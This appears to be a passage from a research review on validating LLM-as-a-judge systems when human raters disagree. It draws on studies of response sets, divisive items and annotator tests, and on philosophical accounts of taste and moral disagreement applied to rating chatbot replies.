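Response sets don't help with every kind of disagreement. In the two-group panel, nobody finds the odorant both pleasant and unpleasant, so the response sets would contain the same 60–40 split as the forced answers. An evaluator who wants to represent both groups still has to keep the distribution.

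### How much worse was the conventional choice?

An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The researchers checked how often each model would agree with the human raters on which comments to hide.

The existing human ratings were forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how many people would have accepted both answers. They tried different values of β, the probability that someone who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". In the "Nice work, genius" example, β is 36/76, or about 0.47.

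Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority answers most often, so the usual check would always select it. It was also the best choice for hiding comments when β was zero, but Mistral Small was better when β was 0.3 or more. At 0.3, Sonnet's decisions were consistent with the human raters' 34.5% less often than Mistral Small's were.

A fairly small β can have a large effect because it changes which comments cross the threshold. If a share *p* of raters call a comment toxic when forced to choose, the share who accept "toxic" is p + β(1 − p). With β at 0.3, that share reaches one half when *p* is about 0.29. A website that relied on forced answers would leave up every comment with a *p* between 0.29 and 0.5, even though at least half the raters could reasonably call it toxic.

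The summary figure for the loss was 34% in the early version. In the published version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the largest loss from choosing judges conventionally was 31%.

The human response sets are also the weakest part of the evidence, because the researchers modeled them instead of collecting them. They argue that a β of 0.3 is plausible because the AI judges' own answers gave 0.32 for Sonnet and 0.44 for Mistral Small. But the other three judges had values between 0.04 and 0.11, and none of these figures comes from people. The experiment shows how badly the usual check could fail, but it doesn't show how often the check does fail.

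Guerdan and colleagues also assume that raters who accept the same answers all have the same chance of picking any given one when forced to choose. This is doubtful because raters have different habits. A cautious rater might call every borderline comment toxic, while a lenient one might call none of them toxic.

### Do models know where people disagree?

A judge might still be useful if it could identify the items people would disagree on. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this on five datasets of yes-or-no judgments. One covered hate speech, another covered which of two chatbot replies was more helpful, and three covered whether a post expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The models had to predict the share of raters who would answer "yes".

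If this share is *p*, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p), which is highest when people are evenly split. The first measure was the correlation between the predicted and real variance across items, which shows whether a model can identify the divisive items. But a model that predicts that 40% of the two-group panel will like the odorant gets the variance exactly right, at 0.24, and the majority wrong. The second measure was therefore the average distance between the predicted and real shares.

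Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chatbots, trained on human preferences, with DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, which had also learned from problems with checkable answers. The ordinary chatbots either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first. The table shows the average distance (lower is better) on items where at least a third of people were in the minority. The last column is for ModernBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on human ratings.

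| Dataset | Chatbots, immediate answer | Chatbots, step by step | Reasoning models | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.094 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |

Reasoning step by step helped the ordinary chatbots on all five datasets. The reasoning models did worse than the chatbots did with step-by-step reasoning, and when the prompt included examples of rated items, they came last among the large models on four of the five datasets. On divisive items, they beat the ordinary chatbots in only 18% of matched comparisons, and making them think for longer rarely helped. But on randomly chosen items, they were closer than the ordinary chatbots to the real shares in 62% of comparisons,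 so the disadvantage is specific to items that divide people.

To find out why, the researchers read the reasoning for 40 items on which a reasoning model and an ordinary one made different predictions. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model focused on the rating instructions and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered how people from different backgrounds might react. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and code, where each problem has one right answer, may encourage the reasoning model's approach.

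None of the large models in the table scored well. A model that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 0.167 on these items, because the real shares all lie between a third and two thirds. ModernBERT beat this limit on four datasets, but on randomly chosen pairs of chatbot replies, the correlation between its predicted variance and the real variance was 0.003. It apparently could not predict which pairs would divide people and may have scored well by predicting a nearly even split for all of them.

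The large models did somewhat better at identifying divisive items. With no examples in the prompt, their average correlations were 0.14 to 0.18 for chatbot replies and 0.36 to 0.37 for hate speech. Some items had as few as four raters, and the resulting noise in the human ratings lowers these figures.

These models date from early 2025, and current ones may do better. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, came closest to the public's answers in the survey test by Grief-Albert and colleagues. But models that are better in general are not necessarily better at this task. In Ni and colleagues' data, increasing a model's size improved its predictions of majority answers more reliably than its predictions for divisive items.

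### Judges and open-ended requests

Some requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", have many good answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studies how people and models rate such answers. It introduces Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests to chatbots. For 50 of these requests, the researchers collected 25 ratings of each of 15 replies, and 25 preferences between the replies in each of ten pairs. The total is 31,250 judgments, with far more per item than in most preference datasets.

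Suppose half of the raters give one metaphor a 5 and another a 3, and the other half do the reverse. Both metaphors average 4. If a reward model scores the first at 4.6 and the second at 3.4, training will push the chatbot towards the first, although people as a whole like both equally. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score for a reply was the probability it assigned to that reply.

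The correlations fell substantially for replies that divided the raters and for replies of similar average quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are less well calibrated to human judgments in these cases.

Part of the fall in correlation would occur even if the judges were equally accurate everywhere. If a judge's scores typically miss the true averages by 0.5 points, and those averages have a standard deviation of 0.8, the correlation is 0.85. Among replies of similar quality, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same errors give a correlation of only 0.51. Divisive replies can have the same problem, because their averages can't be near 1 or 5. Some of the divisive subsets were also tiny. The most divisive 2% of 750 replies is only 15. Comparing the size of the errors as well as the correlations would show more clearly whether the judges get worse.

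In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the study's better-known claim that different models give strikingly similar replies. The three results they reexamine concern the variety of the replies, so their criticism does not apply to the findings about judges.

### The alternative annotator test

An evaluator who has decided how to measure agreement still needs to know how much is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual people. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

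1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters' answers. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a small allowance, ε, which reflects the extra cost of using people.
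5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

The test compares the judge with a person fairly, because both must predict the ratings of the same remaining people. But it rewards closeness to the group, which is a problem when part of the group consistently disagrees. Suppose 100 people rate 100 odorants as pleasant or unpleasant. They all agree on 80 odorants, but on the other 20, the same 60 people disagree with the same 40. We set ε at 0.1.

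A judge that always gives the majority's answer ties with each of the 60 majority raters on every odorant, and the allowance counts those ties as wins. Against each of the 40 minority raters, it ties on 80 odorants and is closer to the remaining raters on 20, so it beats all 100 people and passes. A judge that always answers like the 40 ties with each of them but loses to each of the 60, so it wins against only 40% of the raters. It fails even though it matches 40 people on every odorant, while the judge that passes never gives their answer on the 20 divided odorants.

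Passing the test can therefore justify substituting the judge for one rater when the aim is to find an answer the group shares, but not replacing the whole panel when the evaluator wants to know how people differ, because 100 copies of the judge would all agree about every odorant. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified test for subjective tasks that takes minority opinions into account. Using the minimum of three raters is also risky, because about 22% of the time all three would come from the larger group in a population split 60 to 40.

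*AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a newer version of the test that works even if different people rated different items. The test repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the AI judge's rating, and checks whether the mixed panel's members agree with each other about as much as people alone do. About 100 items are often enough. Language models passed in about half of the real-world tests, and the result depended mainly on the task.

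This version can also favor a judge that always sides with the majority. On an item that splits people 60 to 40, two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time, but the judge agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Replacing one of five people with the judge raises the average agreement between pairs from 52% to about 55%, because the minority view is then less represented on the panel.

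### What to check before replacing people

The easiest check is to run the AI judge several times on the same items. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that AI judges' scores were inconsistent between runs and, in the worst case, almost arbitrary. An evaluator should not mistake this inconsistency for lasting disagreement between people.

The evaluator must also decide what raters should do when two answers seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option where possible. Otherwise, raters can give both a forced answer and a response set, meaning every answer they find reasonable, for a small part of the sample. In their experiments, 100 such pairs of ratings were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete response sets. If only forced answers are available, they recommend comparing distributions instead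 of majority labels.

A single agreement figure can hide where the judge fails. In the example with 100 odorants, the judge that sides with the majority matches 92% of all individual answers but only 60% of answers about the odorants that divide the panel. It agrees with 60 of the raters on every odorant, but with the other 40 on only 80 odorants. Reporting results separately for divisive items and for each rater would show both problems, and a retest could show whether those 40 raters' differing answers are stable.

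If two judges score similarly, the evaluator can repeatedly drop some of the human raters and see whether the same judge still comes first. Bonagiri and colleagues checked rankings of models this way.

The weak correlations that Ni and colleagues found suggest that an AI judge would miss many divisive items if it were used to grade the easy ones and send the rest to people. People should therefore rate a random sample of the items that the judge labels uncontroversial. If they disagree on many of these, the judge should not decide which items people see.

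## Do lessons from smell carry over to values and safety?

When people consistently disagree about whether they like a smell, each is usually right about their own liking. But some questions have a true answer even when people consistently disagree, so some of the raters are wrong. Whether methods for scoring models on smell also suit values and safety depends largely on which kind of question the raters are answering.

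### Questions with and without a true answer

Suppose gas is leaking into a building with 100 people in it, and 90 of them cannot smell the warning odorant added to the gas. Nine of the other ten report a smell. A majority vote would give the wrong answer, that there is no leak, even though the nine reports are strong evidence of a leak. If each person had an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, nine or more of the 100 would do so only about once in a million times.

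Pleasantness is different. When 60 people in the two-group panel like an odorant and 40 dislike it, there may be nothing further for either group to be right about. An evaluator can ask several kinds of question about the same vial, and each has a rough counterpart for a chatbot's reply:

| Question about a vial | What makes an answer true | Question about a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contain sulfur? | The contents of the vial | Is the dose it recommends dangerous? |
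| Does it smell of garlic to you? | Your own perception | Did it offend you? |
| What share of people dislike it? | The population's responses | What share of users found it helpful? |
| Is it pleasant? | Perhaps only each person's response | Is it acceptable? (Philosophers dispute what makes an answer true.) |

Ratings of replies often mix questions of fact, taste and morality. Someone who calls a reply unhelpful may mean that its instructions didn't work, which anyone can check, or that they disliked its tone. Someone who calls a comment offensive may be reporting that it offended them, which is a fact about them, or claiming that there is good reason to take offense, which is a moral judgment. A harm rating usually combines a judgment about how much risk is acceptable with a prediction about what will happen to other people, and that prediction can be false even if every rater shares it.

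Kraus and Kroll sort rating tasks by how much the answer depends on the rater. Counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is an error. Identifying sexist or political language draws on raters' own beliefs and experience, so raters can reasonably disagree. But people make careless mistakes on subjective tasks too, so Kraus and Kroll don't accept every answer as equally valid.

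Disagreements about safety can have several causes at once. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives examples from AI models that rated the safety of chatbot replies. Some disagreed about safe replies to unsafe requests, although their task was to judge only the reply. Others disagreed because the policy didn't cover a case, such as a user who asks for something unsafe in a hypothetical scenario. The models also disagreed about informational replies on sexual behavior because views of sexual content differ.

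Human raters may also disagree less than their labels suggest. For *ToxiREX* (2026), raters reviewed their own disagreements about toxic comments. They first gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and identified cases where both answers were correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. In most of the remaining cases, they interpreted the comment differently but accepted the other interpretation as valid.

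### Hume's qualified judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume argues that it goes too far to say that "a thousand different sentiments, excited by the same object, are all right". The reasoning behind that view is that a feeling makes no claim about the object, so it can't be false. But to Hume, ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

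He uses a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what makes some judges better than others. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Like the people who smelled the gas, the two men had noticed something real that others missed.

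For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of ideal judges, who have good sense, delicate taste and practice, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice. An evaluator who followed Hume would choose raters for these qualities and use their shared answer as the gold label.

It is hard to recognize good judges without already knowing which verdicts are right. Hume replies that whether a critic is practiced or prejudiced is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. In his story about wine tasters, a key found in the barrel proves them right, but a critic of poetry has no such proof. Hume relies instead on general rules drawn from works that have pleased people in many countries and ages, and chatbot replies have no such history. Cultural consensus theory can identify competent people from their agreement with one another, but only if the same answers are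 correct for all of them.

The three psychiatrists who rated replies to mental health messages had much of the training and practice that Hume asks for. Yet their agreement scores on the eight qualities they rated were only about 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 usually considered the lowest acceptable value. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm and least about replies on ADHD. In interviews, Jafari and colleagues found three coherent approaches. One emphasized safety, another keeping the user engaged, and the third the user's culture. Three people are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would divide, but their disagreement shows that expertise doesn't always lead to a joint verdict.

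Jafari and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Qualified judges ought to do well on this question, because researchers can check the predictions against what happened, as the drinkers checked the barrel.

Hume accepts that good judges sometimes disagree without any of them being at fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50, and there is no standard for deciding which preference is right. For such questions, an evaluator could compare a model's answers with the distribution of the good judges' answers.

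Hume is less tolerant about morals. He argues that readers should excuse an old poem's outdated customs but not its approval of vice, and that someone confident in their moral standard is right not to bend it for any author. But confidence is poor evidence that a standard is right, and Hume observes that people on all sides are equally sure of their tastes. He also demands that judges be free of prejudice, yet dismisses the Quran as a "wild and absurd performance".

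### Can people disagree without anyone being wrong?

Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Most of its examples concern taste, but Kölbel also lists moral value as a possible topic.

A short argument seems to show that two people can't disagree without one of them being mistaken. Suppose Ana believes sardines are tasty and Ben believes they are not. If sardines are tasty, Ben believes something untrue, and if they aren't, Ana does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

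Kölbel avoids this conclusion by making truth relative to a perspective. "Sardines are tasty" can be true from Ana's perspective and false from Ben's, and a person is mistaken only if they believe something that is false from their own perspective. If two people disagree about whether a room contains 25 chairs, one of them must still be wrong, because their perspectives can't differ on that. People can also be mistaken about taste, for example if they have forgotten what something was like. An evaluator who took this view of a question would score a model against each person's considered answer.

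MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, objects that views like this leave no real disagreement. Suppose one person says at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting, and another denies it at 3 p.m. One accepts the same claim that the other rejects, but both can be right because Joe may have stood up. If Ana and Ben can both be right in the same way, it is unclear what they disagree about.

Contextualists accept that result. *Judges, Experiencers, and Taste* (Glanzberg, 2022) defends the view that "tasty" always means tasty for someone, even if the speaker doesn't mention anyone. On this view, an evaluator should replace "Is this pleasant?" with a question that specifies for whom, such as "Is this pleasant to you?" or "Is this pleasant to most people in Lyon?", each of which has a true answer.

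But Lasersohn (2005) points out in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* that people who argue about taste do seem to contradict each other. If John says "I'm a doctor", Mary can't sensibly reply "No, I'm not a doctor", but if he says that the chili is tasty, she can naturally reply "No, it isn't". They also don't seem to be arguing about what most people like, since a survey wouldn't convince Mary that a roller coaster she hated was fun.

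Lasersohn concludes, much like Kölbel, that the same claim can be true for one judge and false for another. MacFarlane instead makes the accuracy of a claim depend on whoever is assessing it. At ten, he said fish sticks were delicious, but by his adult tastes he was wrong. Anyone who assesses the boy's claim and the man's by one standard has to reject one of them, so the disagreement is real. MacFarlane suggests that people argue about taste, even though no neutral fact can settle the matter, because arguing encourages them to bring their tastes closer together. On this view, an evaluator who marks a model's answer wrong should say by whose standard it is wrong.

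The evidence from ordinary speech is mixed. Kneer (2022), in *Contextualism vs. Relativism*, reports four experiments with 724 participants, whose use of such words fitted contextualism rather than relativism. Glanzberg, himself a contextualist, notes that other experiments support some forms of relativism and considers the debate unresolved.

Another objection to relativism matters more for ethics. According to *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision*, a faultless disagreement never gives either person a reason to change their mind. That isn't a problem when people disagree about whether sardines taste good, but if thoughtful people think something we do is cruel, their disagreement can be a good reason to reconsider.

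*Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that moral realists, who believe in moral truths, can also accept faultless disagreement if "faultless" describes how people reached their beliefs. One person would still be wrong, but not at fault. Kölbel finds a similar position puzzling, because someone without enough evidence should have withheld judgment. Raters often can't, since most rating tasks require them to pick a label.

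Evaluators can collect ratings without settling this debate. Relativism and contextualism both give them reason to record who gave each answer, and neither implies that the 40 people who disliked the odorant were bad raters. But a theory of the word "tasty" can't establish that "harmful" works the same way, and Lasersohn deliberately leaves open whether "good" does.

### What carries over from smell

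Many of the methods used to study disagreement about smell also work for values because they don't depend on why people disagree. A retest can show whether someone still calls the same reply harmful a month later. Three raters are too few to show how opinions are divided in a population, whether they are judging perfume or hate speech.

People may also share a word but apply it to different things, as with "musky". Hume observed that everyone praises virtue and condemns vice because the words themselves imply praise and blame, and that people discover their differences only when they discuss particular cases. Raters may likewise agree that chatbots should avoid "harmful" replies but have quite different replies in mind.

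Rating scales can also exaggerate disagreement about values. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies on gender-related topics for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Each reply had about three raters, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases, but this counts a 4 and a 5 as different. If everyone hesitated between those two and picked one at random, three raters would differ 75% of the time.

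An average of people's value judgments, like an average of their smell ratings, can fail to match any one person's view. Suppose one psychiatrist wants a chatbot to send a suicidal user straight to emergency services, and another wants it to keep the user talking first. Both might rate a reply 3 out of 5 even though neither would want a patient to read it. Jafari and colleagues warn that training on averages of such ratings could make a chatbot's behavior unpredictable or therapeutically incoherent.

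### Where the analogy breaks down

An argument rarely changes whether someone likes vanilla, but a rater who calls a comment harmless may change their mind on learning that one of its words is a slur. A retest alone would not have revealed that mistake. For moral questions, it can therefore make sense to give raters the relevant facts and other people's reasons before they answer again.

This is risky because people also change their answers to fit in. An evaluator could test for this by showing one group of raters only how others voted and another group only the reasons. If the votes change as many answers as the reasons do, pressure to conform is a likely explanation. The test isn't perfect, since a vote can itself be evidence, as when nine people say they smell gas.

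Moral preferences can also be preferences about how others are treated. If a stranger enjoys a perfume that I dislike, it usually does me no harm. If they enjoy watching a chatbot humiliate people, someone else has to be hurt for them to enjoy it. Raters of pleasantness report their own experience, while raters of harm often judge what will happen to someone else. Counting every answer equally would give a bystander's guess the same weight as the report of the person who was hurt.

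Finally, some disagreements about smell come from receptors, which biologists can test in a laboratory dish without anyone's ratings. Barwich and Lloyd (2022), in *More than meets the AI*, emphasize that smell is more genetically diverse than sight and hearing.

Moral disagreement has no clear counterpart to these receptors. *Just a strange pic* (2025) cites evidence that experience, culture and moral intuitions influence what raters consider harmful, and *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites similar evidence about beliefs, identity and offensiveness. Researchers can't test these influences in a lab dish, and in datasets such as DICES, demographics poorly predict an individual's answers.

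Experience also differs from a receptor in that it can support a judgment as well as explain it. A weak receptor may explain why someone smells nothing in a vial of androstenone, but it is no reason to think the vial is empty. Someone's experience of stalking may explain why a message alarms them and also be good evidence that the message is a threat.

### Should evaluators preserve disagreement for its own sake?

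Language researchers first discarded disagreement between human judgments as noise, then used it as a signal to improve their models. Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should now preserve it as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because it expresses the variety of human values, even if doing so costs more. On this view, evaluators would have a reason to keep individual ratings even if those ratings didn't improve a model's accuracy.

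They recommend publishing each rater's answers and collecting several kinds of feedback, such as ratings, comparisons and written descriptions. They also propose measuring "minority regret", which is how much worse a model serves a minority than a model designed for that group would.

The argument is most convincing for records, because once someone has deleted the individual answers, nobody can find out what the minority thought or whether it was right. It is harder to apply to a model's behavior, because some views are cruel or mistaken. Xu and colleagues want to preserve only legitimate disagreement, but the errors they exclude are of kinds such as sloppiness and misunderstood instructions. Their definition doesn't settle the moral question of whether a sincere, careful and hateful answer is legitimate.

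They also accept that some situations require a single decision. A court has to issue one binding ruling, but judges who disagree can publish dissents that later courts may use. An AI system could likewise make one decision and record the views against it.

Others put more emphasis on the single decision. *VALUEFLOW* calls for evaluations that preserve legitimate diversity while still enforcing minimal safety constraints. A common standard can be useful without being a moral truth. People choose speed limits rather than discover them, but drivers are safer if they all follow the same one. Users can likewise benefit from knowing what a chatbot will refuse to do, and a developer can't enforce a rule that changes with each rater. The weakness is that someone has to write the rule, and the psychiatrists would have written different ones for suicide, where a clear rule might seem most valuable.

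A third view is that the choice of raters decides the result, whatever the evaluator does afterwards. Ali and colleagues tested this by training separate models on different groups' ratings. Women rated the replies as more toxic than men did. Conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did.

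The resulting models differed too. Models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings made a difference of 4.7 points. Training on women's instead of men's ratings improved the toxicity results by 3.4 points. Calling one model better requires a standard for toxicity and emotional awareness that the groups might not share.

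Whom the researchers asked influenced the result, but how they handled disagreement had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote did, although part of the gain may have come from training on about three times as many ratings. People within each group also disagreed a good deal, with alphas for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44, so the choice of population does not fully determine the result.

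Evaluators still have reason to find out who the raters were. Xu and colleagues compare choosing raters to designing a survey, which begins by defining the population. They cite an analysis finding that developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting raters' backgrounds after 2022. Knowing those backgrounds doesn't settle who should have been chosen, which depends on whether the evaluator wants the views of the public, the model's users or the people it could harm.

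### One reply under each position

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to lose weight before a wedding, and it recommends skipping breakfast and eating no more than 1,200 calories a day. Of 100 raters, 88 call the reply harmless. The other 12, who have all recovered from eating disorders, call it harmful. When asked again a month later, each rater gives the same answer as before.

| Position | What the evaluator would treat as correct |
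|---|---|
| Hume | The joint verdict of informed, unprejudiced judges, if they reach one |
| Kölbel | "Harmless" for the 88 and "harmful" for the 12, if harm is like taste |
| Contextualism | A separate answer for each group of users that the question could be about |
| MacFarlane | The verdict by the assessor's own standard, which the evaluator should state |
| Variation as an end in itself | The 88–12 split, with a record of who gave each answer and why |
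| One enforceable standard | Whatever the published rule on diet advice implies |
| The population decides | "Harmless" for this panel, "harmful" for one made up mostly of people who have had eating disorders |

Kölbel's position fits this case worst. Researchers could study whether such advice causes relapses, and if it does, the 88 were wrong about that, however consistently they answered. The 12 may resemble the people who could smell the gas. But their experience could mislead them about how often relapses happen, so Hume would want to hear from clinicians and people who have followed such advice without trouble.

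Contextualism helps separate the disagreements. "Harmless to most users" and "harmful to people with a history of eating disorders" could both be true, and all 100 raters might accept both if asked about each separately. They could still disagree about whether the chatbot should send the reply to a stranger whose history it doesn't know. That depends on how much usefulness to most people is worth giving up to protect a few, and more facts about relapses would help answer that question but wouldn't settle it.

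Preserving the 88–12 split would keep the objectors' warning in the data, which a majority label would erase. But a model that correctly predicted that 12% of people would object could still send the reply every time. A rule would prevent that, such as one that forbids the chatbot to give calorie targets until it has asked about eating disorders. If the developer based the rule on a vote of the original panel, the 12 objectors would be outvoted. If it instead let any consistent objection block a reply, a group that objected to all diet advice could block that too.

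Unlike the maker of a single perfume, the chatbot can also write something different for each user. It could ask about the user's health before giving any numbers, or suggest changes that don't involve a calorie limit. The evaluator could then show the new reply to both groups and check whether the 12 still consider it harmful and whether the 88 still find it useful.
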